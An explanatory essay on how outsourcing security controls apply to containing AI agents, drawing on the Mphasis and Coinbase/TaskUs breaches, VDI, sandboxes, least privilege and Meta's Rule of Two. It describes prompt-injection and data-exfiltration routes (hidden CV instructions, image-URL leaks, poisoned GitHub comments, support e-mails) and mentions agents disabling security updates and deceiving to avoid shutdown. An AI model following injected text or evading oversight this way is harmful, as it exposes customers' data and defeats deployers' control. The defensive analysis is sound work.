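# Outsourcing security controls and what they teach about containing AI agents

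## Outsourced work, AI agents and the case for comparing them

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another firm, often abroad, to run a business function such as customer support, IT help or accounting. The client buys the service and owns the systems and data that the workers use. The provider hires, trains and supervises those workers. Someone who calls a bank in New York may therefore reach a person in Pune or Manila whom the bank never interviewed but who can see the caller's account.

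Clients and providers have spent decades developing ways to make this arrangement tolerably safe. They lock down the workers' computers, narrow their permissions, record their sessions, split sensitive tasks between people, check backgrounds and write penalties into contracts. Companies have begun to give much the same access to AI agents. These programs can look up an account and issue a refund with little or no human involvement. Several security vendors and writers on management argue that the outsourcing controls, or similar ones, should also apply to agents.

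### Why support work requires access

Support workers need access to customer records to do their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists processing payments and reviewing and changing customer accounts among the typical duties of customer service representatives. A representative also has to see a disputed charge to explain it. A typical caller to an IT help desk has forgotten a password, so the worker needs to be able to reset passwords. A worker who can reset a password for an account's owner can just as easily reset it for an impostor. A client can hide some fields and cap the size of some transactions, but it cannot remove all access and still have a support service.

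Distance makes the access harder to supervise. *Reining in Outsourcing Risk*, a strategy+business article prompted by a run of breaches at contractors in 2005, quotes Jon Watts, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, as saying that client companies are "one layer removed" from control over what goes on. His colleague Paul Fielding added that a client that outsources a task remains responsible for it. He complained of contracts in which clients tried to sign that responsibility away and left vendors to check themselves.

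### The Mphasis theft

One of those breaches took place at Mphasis, an Indian provider that ran a call centre in Pune for Citibank. Three customer service agents worked there for six months, until December 2004. According to E-Commerce Times' *Indian Call Center Fraud Case Highlights Need for Change*, they won the trust of four American customers and obtained their PINs and other account details. The head of the Pune police's cybercrime cell told IT World Canada that the three took the details with them when they resigned. They and their accomplices then used false e-mail accounts and the SWIFT interbank network to move money into their own accounts and fake ones set up for the purpose. The transfers began in the last week of February 2005, according to Business Standard's *MphasiS gets cracking on theft case*, and continued into April.

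The account holders noticed the loss first and told Citibank, which went to the police. Officers caught one suspect when he walked into a Pune bank to ask about an account. Early reports put the loss at $300,000 to $350,000, with 12 people under arrest. Outlook India's *Swindlers' List* later gave $426,000 and 16 accused. Police recovered about $23,000 from the home of a suspect's relative.

Providers took care over security at the time. Outlook India reports that workers left their phones and pens in lockers, cameras covered the cubicles, and many terminals had no drive or e-mail for copying data out. Mphasis could cut off a worker's access three minutes after a resignation. These measures protect the client's systems and the work floor, but here the customers handed over their PINs themselves. Once the three had the PINs, closing their work accounts made no difference. When IT World Canada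 reported the arrests, it was still not known how they had got the account details out of the building, though there were only four sets, few enough to memorise.

MphasiS (2005), as the company then spelled its name, announced an internal inquiry and new protective measures without describing them. A representative told E-Commerce Times that the firm was pleased its "detection systems worked", which is hard to reconcile with a police account in which the victims raised the alarm.

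The case is weak evidence that foreign call centres are more dangerous than domestic ones, though critics of offshoring were quick to cite it. Ravi Aron, a Wharton professor who studied outsourcing, told strategy+business that no data supported the belief that foreign centres were more dangerous, and that an Indian worker could do less with a stolen American Social Security number than an American could. Watts suspected that firms reported few of their violations. If so, there were no sound figures for either side of the comparison between countries. The risk that the Mphasis case illustrates exists wherever a client gives account access to people it does not supervise.

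### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out steps towards a task. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, search the order database, issue a refund or send an e-mail. The model receives the task and a description of the tools, and produces a request to use one of them. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request, until the task is finished. If a customer writes that a parcel never came, an agent might look up the order, check the courier's record, refund the money and write the reply.

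Official and commercial definitions agree on most of this. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it to take discretionary actions. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in its reply to NIST that the term has no settled definition, but said the common thread is that agents determine what actions to take and then take them. This discretion matters for security because a conventional refund program follows rules written in advance, whereas an agent works out its own steps, and its owner learns afterwards what they were.

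The deployer, the organisation that runs an agent on its own systems or data, is like the client in outsourcing. The model developer, the company that trains and supplies the model inside the agent, is roughly like the provider, and the agent does the worker's job. Deployers have few developers to choose from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. It also looked for public information on safety and found none for 135 of the 240 entries it tried to fill in, so a deployer will often find little about how its supplier prepared the agent.

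The parallel is looser when it comes to supervision. A BPO provider employs team leaders who watch the workers every day, but a model developer does not normally supervise what an agent does inside a particular deployer's systems. That responsibility falls to the deployer, or to a software company that has built a product on the developer's model. Many deployers therefore have two suppliers, but neither supervises the agent daily as a team leader would.

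The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns of the risks with a hypothetical case in which an AI agent does a support worker's job. An organisation sets up the agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component without checking closely what that component may do, and grants broad access at the start. An attacker who breaks into the component can then reach sensitive account functions through the agent, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation grants the same kind of access that the Pune call centre gave its staff, and for the same reason.

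### Three sources of harm

Treating a worker or a program as untrusted means taking into account that it could cause harm through error, manipulation or intent, without assuming that it will. For example, a provider that searches every bag at the door, including the chief executive's, is not accusing anyone. Discussions of "insider risk" or "AI risk" often fail to distinguish between error, manipulation and intent, although they call for different remedies.

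Mistakes are probably the most familiar of the three. Aron called mistakes in outsourcing "operational risk", and told strategy+business that they mostly arise when the provider has not fully understood what the client wants. Agents can also misunderstand a request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all e-mails from the last month and all e-mails from a certain person. The user meant only the e-mails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every e-mail that fits either. Repetition does not eliminate such errors because, as researchers at Princeton University told NIST, the same agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently produces different outcomes.

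Manipulation starts with an outsider, such as a caller who poses as a customer and talks a support worker into resetting a password. The equivalent for agents is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text placed in its input as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a line hidden in a job applicant's CV that tells a screening system to approve the candidate. Outsiders can also plant hidden behaviours, called backdoors, in a model before the deployer receives it, a danger that NIST lists separately.

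In Pune, the problem was the workers' own aims; no outsider had to deceive the three agents. Aron called this strategic risk, and he applied the term to providers as well as their staff, for instance to a firm that quietly understaffs a contract. For an AI agent, "aims" means whatever objective it pursues in practice and does not imply inner wishes; Staufer and colleagues give a similar caution about their own use of such words. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require reboots. They add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown.

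Some cases are hard to classify. A bribed worker has his own motives but is paid by an outsider, as in the 2025 theft of customer data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. With agents, it can be hard to distinguish a mistake from a wrong aim at all. Anthropic describes a hypothetical agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it has permission to read. This involves no malfunction or attack. Anthropic points out that the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on acts being "without lawful authority", and this agent arguably had authority for every step. NIST avoids the distinction by putting all harm from uncompromised models into one category.

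It is still useful to distinguish the sources of failure, because few controls work equally well on all of them. Training call-centre workers reduces errors but does little to stop a determined thief. A filter for hidden instructions in incoming documents will not catch an agent that has misread an honest request. A cap on refund size limits the damage per refund whatever the cause, which is one reason to look first at controls that do not depend on knowing the cause.

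### The case for the comparison

Citrix, which sells software for remote desktops and secure access, made the comparison directly in August 2025. It began with a demonstration in which researchers hid malicious instructions in documentation and got AI coding agents to run destructive commands. Citrix saw this as social engineering, the practice of tricking people, applied to agents. It likened trying to build a model that nobody can fool to trying to hire a person who will never fall for a phishing e-mail, and thought it no better to restrict an agent so heavily that it cannot do its job. Citrix argued that companies should assume agents will be compromised, as they already do with staff, and secure the work itself.

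Citrix wants each agent to have its own identity instead of borrowing the login of the person it works for, since an agent without one is like a worker in the building without a badge. Permissions should follow the agent's role. Logs and session recordings should show what each agent saw and did, software should flag unusual behaviour, and a human should approve sensitive operations. These are nearly the same controls that Citrix says companies use for human workers.

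It is also nearly a list of what Citrix sells. The company writes that it has spent 35 years building guardrails for human workers and that the same controls now "need to extend to AI workers". The argument may be right despite the commercial motive, but Citrix gives no evidence in the post that the controls work as well on agents as on people. Its own description hints that they may not, because it presents the agent as unlike any call-centre worker, with "zero skepticism", and as a potential insider threat that never sleeps or questions an order.

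In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) makes a more qualified case for the comparison. He argues that much of the resistance to handing work to agents resembles a moral panic. Managers have always delegated and companies have always outsourced, and he thinks the old tests still apply: the nature of the task, the controls on it, and who remains accountable. Whoever hands over the work must specify the result, give the necessary authority and no more, monitor progress, verify the output and answer for it. His two cautionary examples are the collapse of Barings Bank, a failure of human delegation, and the delays to Boeing's 787, a failure of ordinary outsourcing.

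Spinellis disagrees with Citrix about how closely an agent resembles an employee. He argues that an agent often won't hesitate, object, or notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd, as a conscientious employee might. Managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people, but they have had no such practice with fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. He concludes that agents need "tighter technical controls" than people do, including tests, spending limits, review gates and actions that are easy to reverse. He would limit agents to bounded tasks that a competent person can check, and would not let them make irreversible financial transactions. His essay reports no trials of these measures, but its reasoning is more careful than Citrix's because he considers which safeguards are lost when an agent replaces a person.

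Government bodies are closer to Spinellis's position. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but they warn that governance designed for humans does not always translate to agents. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude a good deal of customer support. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that basic security principles remain relevant and will need adaptation. NIST had also asked whether practices from fields outside AI and cybersecurity could help. Two candidates are outsourcing and personnel security, which is the vetting and monitoring of people in sensitive jobs.

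How much each control needs adapting depends largely on three differences between an outsourced worker and an agent. First, an agent works faster, and Spinellis estimates that it can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. Second, a deployer can run many identical instances of one agent at once, while a provider has to recruit its workers one by one. Third, an agent can't be held legally accountable as a worker can, since the Pune police could arrest the three former call-centre workers but nobody can sue or jail an agent.

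## Confining the workplace: virtual desktops and clean rooms

A client can decide where the work takes place before it decides what a worker may do. Confinement keeps the client's data in an environment the client controls, with limited ways out, whether the worker is careless, deceived or dishonest. Outsourcing clients confine work digitally with virtual desktops and physically with clean rooms. Software companies have now also built virtual desktops for AI agents.

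### How a virtual desktop works

Virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI) runs a worker's desktop on the client's servers and sends the worker only a picture of the screen. The worker's own computer acts as little more than a monitor and keyboard.

To start a session, a worker in Manila opens a small program or a web page and enters a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token. Software called a connection broker then checks which desktops the worker may use and assigns one. The desktop is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a server in the client's data centre or a rented cloud.

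The support applications run on that server. The server draws the desktop as it would for a monitor, compresses the image and sends it to Manila over an encrypted connection. When the worker clicks on a customer's name or types an order number, the worker's computer sends back the position of the click or the keys pressed. The server passes these to the application, which looks up the customer, and then sends a new image to Manila. The customer's file stays on the server. A thief who steals the laptop finds no customer records on it, and when the worker resigns, the client can close one account without recovering any files.

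Remote desktop software also has convenience features that can let data out. With a shared clipboard, a worker can copy a list of account numbers in the session and paste it into a private e-mail on the laptop. USB redirection makes a memory stick in the laptop appear as a drive on the virtual desktop. Redirected printing sends documents to the printer beside the worker, and drive sharing lets a browser in the session save downloads to the laptop. If the client company treats the workers as untrusted, it turns off all of these features.

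The virtual desktop also has its own network connection. If it can reach webmail or a file-sharing site, a worker can upload a customer list from inside the session without copying it to the laptop. The client therefore needs egress control, meaning rules on where data or network traffic may go when it leaves an environment. A support desktop might be allowed to reach only the customer database and the telephone system.

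Some clients instead use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that joins the worker's computer to the client's network. The applications may then run on the worker's computer and leave files there, so the client has to trust that machine. *‘Offshore Development Centre’ to ‘remote working’* (2022), a paper by the Indian arm of the accounting firm KPMG, describes clients choosing between a VDI and a VPN, run by either the client or the provider, and deciding whether the client, the provider or the worker owns the computer the worker uses. Some combinations expose the client to about the same technology risk as its own employees working from home. Others require the provider to add controls, which the client then has to monitor.

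### The clean room and the move home

A virtual desktop still has to show the worker the customer's record, and anyone who can see a record can write it down or photograph it. Providers therefore use clean rooms, which are guarded work floors where phones, paper and storage devices are banned. Workers leave their belongings in lockers and pass a guard or badge reader to enter, and team leaders and cameras monitor the floor. Mphasis had many of these controls in Pune. A clean room cannot stop a worker from memorising a few records, but it makes copying thousands much harder.

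The COVID-19 pandemic sent many of these workers home. The virtual desktop worked there much as before, but the clean room's physical controls were gone. KPMG contrasts the offshore centre, which had strict entry controls and a separate network, with homes that had no defined work area. Workers connected through household Wi-Fi or a mobile dongle, sometimes on their own computers. KPMG considered this arrangement inherently weak for close oversight.

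Clients and providers tried to replace the controls they had lost. They approved the network addresses from which workers could connect, blocked public websites on work machines, and tracked who was using each device and from where. For physical security, KPMG lists privacy filters for screens, signed declarations from workers about secure habits, and spot checks of home desks over video. These physical measures are much weaker than a guard at the door. A video check shows the desk only during the call, so a worker can pick up a phone as soon as it ends.

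KPMG also describes an American conglomerate whose providers had sent their staff home. The conglomerate required a second proof of identity at login and barred dedicated staff from using personal computers. It granted exceptions where providers could not meet its rules, for example when a departing worker could not return equipment on the last day. KPMG gives no figures on thefts by home workers, so its ranking of the risks is based on professional judgement.

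### Photographs of the screen at TaskUs

A large theft from the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase shows how a camera can be used to steal customer data. Since 2017 TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, had supplied Coinbase with customer service staff, some at a centre in Indore, India. Criminals bribed support workers to hand over customer records, then phoned the customers, posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded them to transfer their cryptocurrency. Coinbase disclosed the theft on May 15, 2025, and said it affected more than 69,000 customers.

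In *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, Weiss and Roberts (2025) traced the scheme to a loose network of young, English-speaking hackers known as "the Comm". A person who claimed to be one of them told the reporters that his group had bribed the workers and collected the data, while others specialised in deceiving the customers. Two security researchers who had also spoken with him found him credible. A source familiar with wages at TaskUs said workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month.

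The account of the photographs comes from a civil complaint that customers' lawyers amended in September 2025, and no court has yet tested its claims. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), the lawyers allege that one Indore employee began stealing records in September 2024, and that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues. They say that the buyers paid $200 a picture, that she sometimes photographed as many as 200 accounts in a day, and that her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. Citing a former employee, they also allege that team leaders and operations managers took part.

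At that price, three pictures would have earned a worker about a month's wages. At the upper end of the allegations, selling 200 pictures would have brought in $40,000 in a day, which is less plausible. Perhaps the buyers did not pay for every picture, or one of the numbers is too high.

TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit". It told Weiss that it had found only two employees who stole customer data, and disputed that the infiltration went further. It also said the criminals had targeted other outsourcing firms and Coinbase's own employees. TaskUs confirmed that it laid off 226 employees serving Coinbase in Indore in January 2025. The plaintiffs say it laid them off because it could not identify everyone involved. They also allege that in February it fired the human resources team that was investigating, as part of a "pattern of concealment".

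Accounts also differ on how the theft was discovered and when it began. In its *Notice of Data Breach* to customers, Coinbase said its own monitoring had detected the improper access. TaskUs said it had reported the activity to Coinbase immediately. Coinbase dated the start of the theft to December 2024, about three months later than the plaintiffs do.

According to the letter, the thieves may have obtained names, addresses, telephone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances, transaction histories and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They did not get passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, so they could not empty an account themselves. But they could sound like the exchange by reciting a customer's recent transactions over the telephone, and customers who believed them moved the money.

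The criminals demanded $20 million, and Coinbase refused. It offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions, promised to reimburse customers who had lost money, and ended its relationship with TaskUs. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. Coinbase booked $307 million in expenses for the theft in that summer's results, according to Fortune (2025), and its quarterly filing (Coinbase, 2026) shows a further $8.6 million in net losses in the first three months of 2026. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest in India of a former customer service agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). The customers' lawsuits continued, and in February 2026 the US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent another one to the federal court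 in New York that was handling them together. Coinbase planned to ask that court for arbitration.

Neither Fortune investigation describes the digital controls on the Indore computers, so we cannot judge from this case how well those controls worked. But even if Coinbase had blocked the clipboard, the USB ports, the printer and every outside website, a worker with a phone could still have photographed the screen, as with any virtual desktop. If the workers took their pictures at the service centre, phones had got onto the work floor. A ban on phones depends on the people who enforce it, and if the plaintiffs are right about the team leaders, some of those people were involved in the theft.

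### A desktop for an agent

Many business applications have no API and work only through a screen. A computer-using agent can operate them as a person would. The model receives a screenshot, returns a click or some typing, and then receives another screenshot. This closely resembles a VDI session, with the model in place of the worker in Manila.

*Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes a virtual desktop that Microsoft sells for AI agents to work in. It is a version of the company's Cloud PC, a Windows desktop that runs in Microsoft's data centres. The agents' desktops use the same virtual machines as those Microsoft rents out for human workers, and administrators manage them with the same tools. An agent checks a desktop out of a shared pool when it has a task and returns it when the task is done. A person can take control at any point, for instance to make a difficult decision or enter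 a credential, and then hand the desktop back.

Each agent has its own identity, as Citrix recommends, and proves it with a cryptographic credential, so there is no password to steal. Auditors can then tell the agent's actions from a person's in the audit logs. Microsoft also provides session logs and lets a company group the desktops by team or workload and apply the same policies across each group.

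Microsoft (2026) made Windows 365 for Agents generally available in the week of June 1, 2026, after a preview limited to the United States, and added a check that blocks agents on desktops that do not meet the company's security rules. A desktop on demand costs $0.40 per hour of use, according to Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents*. Customers also need licences for Microsoft's agent and device management products, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents*. At $0.40 an hour, cost is unlikely to be a reason to run an agent on an employee's own machine, where it could reach everything the employee can.

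Microsoft's announcement focuses more on keeping intruders out than on preventing data from leaving. Nobody can connect to a Cloud PC directly from the internet, because the Cloud PC and the user's device each make an outgoing connection to Microsoft's cloud, which links them. The announcement does not cover blocks on the clipboard, USB devices or printing. Those blocks matter less for an agent, which has no laptop or printer beside it. The websites and services the desktop can reach matter more, and the deployer has to decide which to allow through its own policies.

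A picture of the screen has to leave the desktop because the model needs it to choose the next step. If the model runs on its developer's servers, any customer records on the screen go there too. The deployer has to accept this or run a model on its own servers.

### Disposable sandboxes and egress control

Agents that write and run their own programs need tighter confinement than an ordinary desktop gives them. The usual solution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do little damage to anything outside. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a detailed design for agents that maintain computer systems on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. The design assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the agent, and requires every safeguard to hold even then. It does not count training and filters as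 a barrier, though they may make bad behaviour less likely.

In Podala Narasimha's design, each session gets a new sandbox that the system discards afterwards. The sandbox holds no credentials, cannot alter its own system files, and has fixed limits on memory and processing. It also isolates programs more strongly than a container, the standard package for running a program on a shared server. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. The sandbox adds a second kernel between the program and the shared one.

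Deleting the sandbox after each session prevents anything planted in it from surviving into the next. A sandbox that several users share over time can pass one user's data, or an attacker's instructions, to another user. Any pool of reusable desktops carries the same risk, so a deployer should find out what the supplier erases between tasks. Deleting the sandbox does not remove an agent's long-term memory, so an instruction hidden in notes the agent saves for later sessions will still survive.

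Podala Narasimha's design blocks all network traffic by default and permits only a few destinations. The agent can look up network addresses, contact the model and reach a gateway, a checkpoint through which all its requests to other systems must pass. The gateway checks both what is being requested and who is requesting it. The systems behind the gateway hold the credentials, so the agent never has them. Sandboxes normally have no access to the outside internet. If a task needs it, a person has to approve, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

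The design also covers ordinary model errors with no attacker present, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow the work. He also wrote it for agents that run infrastructure. A support agent can work without most outside websites but still needs a way to answer customers.

### Ways out for an agent

An agent is in one respect easier to confine than a person, because everything it discloses has to pass through software, which the deployer can in principle inspect or block. It cannot photograph the screen with a phone, and it keeps no memory of the work beyond any notes the deployer lets it keep. But many ordinary software functions can carry data out, including some that do not look like ways of sending anything.

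E-mail is the most obvious way for an agent to leak data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that any tool that can make a web request can pass information to an attacker, even if its only purpose is to load an image. For example, an agent might write a reply containing an image whose web address ends with a customer's telephone number. When the reader's program fetches the image, it sends the whole address to the server that hosts it, and the server's owner can read the number in the log. A link works the same way once somebody clicks on it.

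An agent can also leak data by writing to a shared folder or adding a note to a support ticket that outsiders can read. Willison describes an attack on a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could post a public comment containing instructions, and an agent that read the comment could use the tool's intended functions to fetch material from a private project and publish it in a proposed change to the code.

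Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks of this general kind, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of these leaks quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such after-the-fact egress control helps only with routes that somebody has found. A company that assembles an agent from several suppliers' tools has to look for the routes itself.

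### The Rule of Two

Willison's simpler test is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is dangerous because an attacker can use that content to instruct it to fetch the data and send it out. Models cannot reliably separate their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read, so Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

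Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned this into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending messages, so it covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting an account, even if no data leaves the company.

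The rule applies to a session because everything the agent reads during it stays in its context, the text the model uses to choose each step. A malicious sentence in the first document can therefore affect what the agent does an hour later, whereas a new session starts with a clean context. Meta allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent could search the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

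The rule is attractive because it does not require anyone to recognise an attack, just as a guard who bans all phones does not have to work out which worker plans to take photographs. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent that handles only trusted material but can change live systems. It satisfies the rule but could still break those systems by misunderstanding a request.

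### A support agent that reads e-mail

A support agent that answers customers' e-mails has all three properties from its first message. Anyone can write to a support address, so the input is untrustworthy. The agent needs account records to answer, and it sends replies and perhaps issues refunds. An attacker could complain about a late parcel and add a line telling the agent to include another customer's address in the reply. If the agent obeys, it sends the data out in an ordinary support e-mail.

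The deployer can do little to restrict the agent's input. Meta suggests that a personal e-mail assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a company has to accept messages from strangers. Even a genuine customer may forward a message that somebody else wrote.

A company could instead deny the agent access to sensitive data. An agent without access to accounts can explain the returns policy or opening hours, and a successful attack on it would expose no customer records. This fits the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, but people would still have to handle disputed charges and missing parcels.

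The remaining choice is to restrict what the agent can send or change. It can draft each reply for a person to check and send, which satisfies the rule but gives up part of the saving. Meta also accepts an agent that writes only to trusted recipients. For support, a deployer could send replies only to the address on the customer's account, even if the message came from a different one, and strip out images and any links the agent composed. Refunds could go only to the card used for the order.

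A fixed recipient is not enough, because the attacker may be a registered customer asking for somebody else's details. The software around the agent should therefore give it permission to open only the record of the customer who owns that address. Then the agent's replies can disclose a customer's information only to that customer's own address. A thief who has broken into the customer's mailbox will still receive the reply, and a customer may still talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but one malicious e-mail could no longer extract the records of thousands of other people.

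Another option is to split the work between two sessions. The first has no access to any accounts. It reads the e-mail and fills in a short form with an order number and a type of request chosen from a fixed list. The second sees only the form and handles the account. The form must not allow free text. If the agent that reads the e-mail can pass on a summary in its own words, the summary can include an attacker's instruction, which the agent with account access will then read.

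### Harm through the permitted channel

Confinement limits what a worker or an agent can reach, but either one needs some access to do the work. The workers in Indore needed to open customer accounts, and opening one to steal from it looks the same on the server as opening one to help. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still refund the wrong order, close an account the customer wanted to keep, or e-mail a customer false information.

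OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take. A gateway can help by checking the details of each request. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a rule that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running but never reduce the number to zero. In customer support, a similar rule could reject any refund above $100 or to an unfamiliar card, but it could not verify that a customer asking for $90 never received the parcel.

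## Limiting access: least privilege for contractors and agents

A worker on a locked-down desktop can still misuse everything the desktop lets her open, so clients also try to limit what she can open. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised in 1975, is to give each worker or program only the access its job needs. In practice, how much access that is depends largely on whether the job means a position that somebody holds for two years or a ticket that she closes in four minutes. Outsourcing clients have mostly set permissions for the position, but AI agents have revived interest in setting them for each ticket.

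### How clients limit a contractor's access

The usual method is role-based access control. An administrator defines a role, such as first-line billing support, and gives it permission to view accounts, correct addresses, and refund up to $50. Workers receive the role when they join the team and lose it when they leave. A team leader might have another role that allows larger refunds. The administrator maintains a few dozen roles instead of thousands of individual permission lists.

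Each worker also needs a named account. A provider with high turnover may want a whole shift to share one login, but then the records won't show who opened a customer's file. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates three functions that a shared login mixes up. Authentication confirms who somebody is, authorization determines what that person may do, and auditability lets everyone involved check that nobody has altered the credentials.

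Some permissions are too dangerous to leave in force. An IT contractor may need administrator rights on a payroll server for one hour a month. With just-in-time access, he requests the rights, a manager or an automated workflow approves them, and they expire when the hour is up. With standing access, he would keep the rights even when his current task didn't need them, so a thief who stole his login on any day of the month would also gain administrator rights on the payroll server.

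The client can also keep the password from the contractor. A program called a credential vault stores it, opens the connection to the server, enters the password and gives him the open session. He makes the repair without learning the password, so he cannot write it down or take it with him when he resigns.

### Why outsourcing settled for roles

A role covers everything its holder might have to do, so it always grants more access than a single ticket requires. A worker answering a question about opening hours can still look up accounts and issue refunds. To close this gap, somebody would have to reset her permissions for every ticket. If a provider has 500 workers who each handle 40 tickets a day, that means 20,000 changes a day. At a minute each, they would occupy about 42 administrators full time.

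In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) says companies settled for granting access by role because of this burden, although granting it by task had been the stated ideal since 1975. He argues that agents remove the obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which a program can read to work out the permissions in a fraction of a second. In this one respect, he considers an agent easier to govern than an employee.

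The contrast is less sharp in outsourcing than Noyan suggests, because many support workers also receive their tasks as written tickets. A client could use the ticket to limit which customer's record the worker can open. Under such a rule, the TaskUs employee accused of photographing accounts could have opened only the accounts of customers who had contacted support. The rule is harder to apply to phone calls, because the worker learns what the caller wants only during the conversation and may need a different tool halfway through.

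### Card numbers the worker never hears

Clients can also use data masking, which lets a worker complete a transaction without seeing the sensitive data in it. The most familiar version replaces all but the last four digits of a card number with asterisks. Telephone payments are harder to mask because the caller traditionally reads the card number aloud. The worker hears it, types it in, and could write it down, and the call recording preserves it.

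The PCI Security Standards Council's *Protecting Telephone-Based Payment Card Data* (2018), the card industry's guidance on the problem, describes one technique in which callers enter their card number on the telephone keypad. Each key produces its own pair of tones, which anyone with a recording could decode, so software replaces them with a flat tone before the sound reaches the worker. Call Center Times' *Semafone Advises Contact Centers on Updated PCI Guidance*, a press release from a company that sells such software, explains that the worker stays on the line throughout, while the card data bypasses the contact centre and goes to the payment processor.

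Some masking products have to detect a keypad tone before they can cover it, so the first part of the tone may get through. Sabio's *New guidance rings the changes for securing telephone payments* quotes the guidance's name for this, "DTMF bleed" (DTMF is the technical term for keypad tones). Masking also protects only the data that customers enter through the masked channel, so it cannot stop a dishonest worker from asking the caller to read the number out. The Pune workers obtained PINs from customers who trusted them.

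### Placeholders for agents

The same idea works for an agent. Suppose a customer types a card number into a chat window. A filter replaces it with a placeholder such as CARD_1 before the text reaches the model, and stores the real number elsewhere. The agent reads the conversation, decides that a refund is due and requests "refund $40 to CARD_1". A conventional program, which the deployer trusts because it follows fixed rules, checks the request, inserts the real number and sends it to the payment processor. The agent receives only confirmation that the refund went through. The model developer never receives the card number, even if the model runs on the developer's servers.

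The trusted program must also control where it inserts each value. If a malicious e-mail gets the agent to write CARD_1 in a reply, and the program fills in every placeholder it finds, the number leaks anyway. The program should insert card numbers only in requests to the payment processor. Some tasks need a fact about the hidden value, such as whether an address is in France, and the program can supply that fact without revealing the address. The filter will sometimes miss a number, perhaps because the customer spelled it out in words.

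South and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an agent that books flights. A user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the limit would hold only if the model behaved reliably and resisted attacks. They prefer that the user authorise the agent to buy from specific booking services, which store the card and enforce a spending limit themselves.

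Passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that programs present in place of passwords) need the same treatment as card numbers. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's platform for running agents, which puts the agent and its tools in separate containers. If a tool needs a password to reach a database, the password stays in the tool's container and never enters the agent's. An attacker who takes over the agent can still misuse the tool, but cannot copy the password and use it elsewhere.

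Agyn also gives each running copy of an agent its own cryptographic identity, which can reach only services on an approved list. By default, the platform stops an agent after five minutes of inactivity and deletes its identity. The next message starts a fresh copy. This is much stricter than the control on human workers, whose accounts typically last as long as their employment. Benkovich and Valkov report no attacks against the platform, and they list a firm spending cap as a planned feature.

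Giving an agent its own identity also lets other systems recognize it as an agent. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens everything, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. South and colleagues want the credential to show that the user is an AI agent, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The portal could then have requested that a human review the video.

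### Nine seconds at PocketOS
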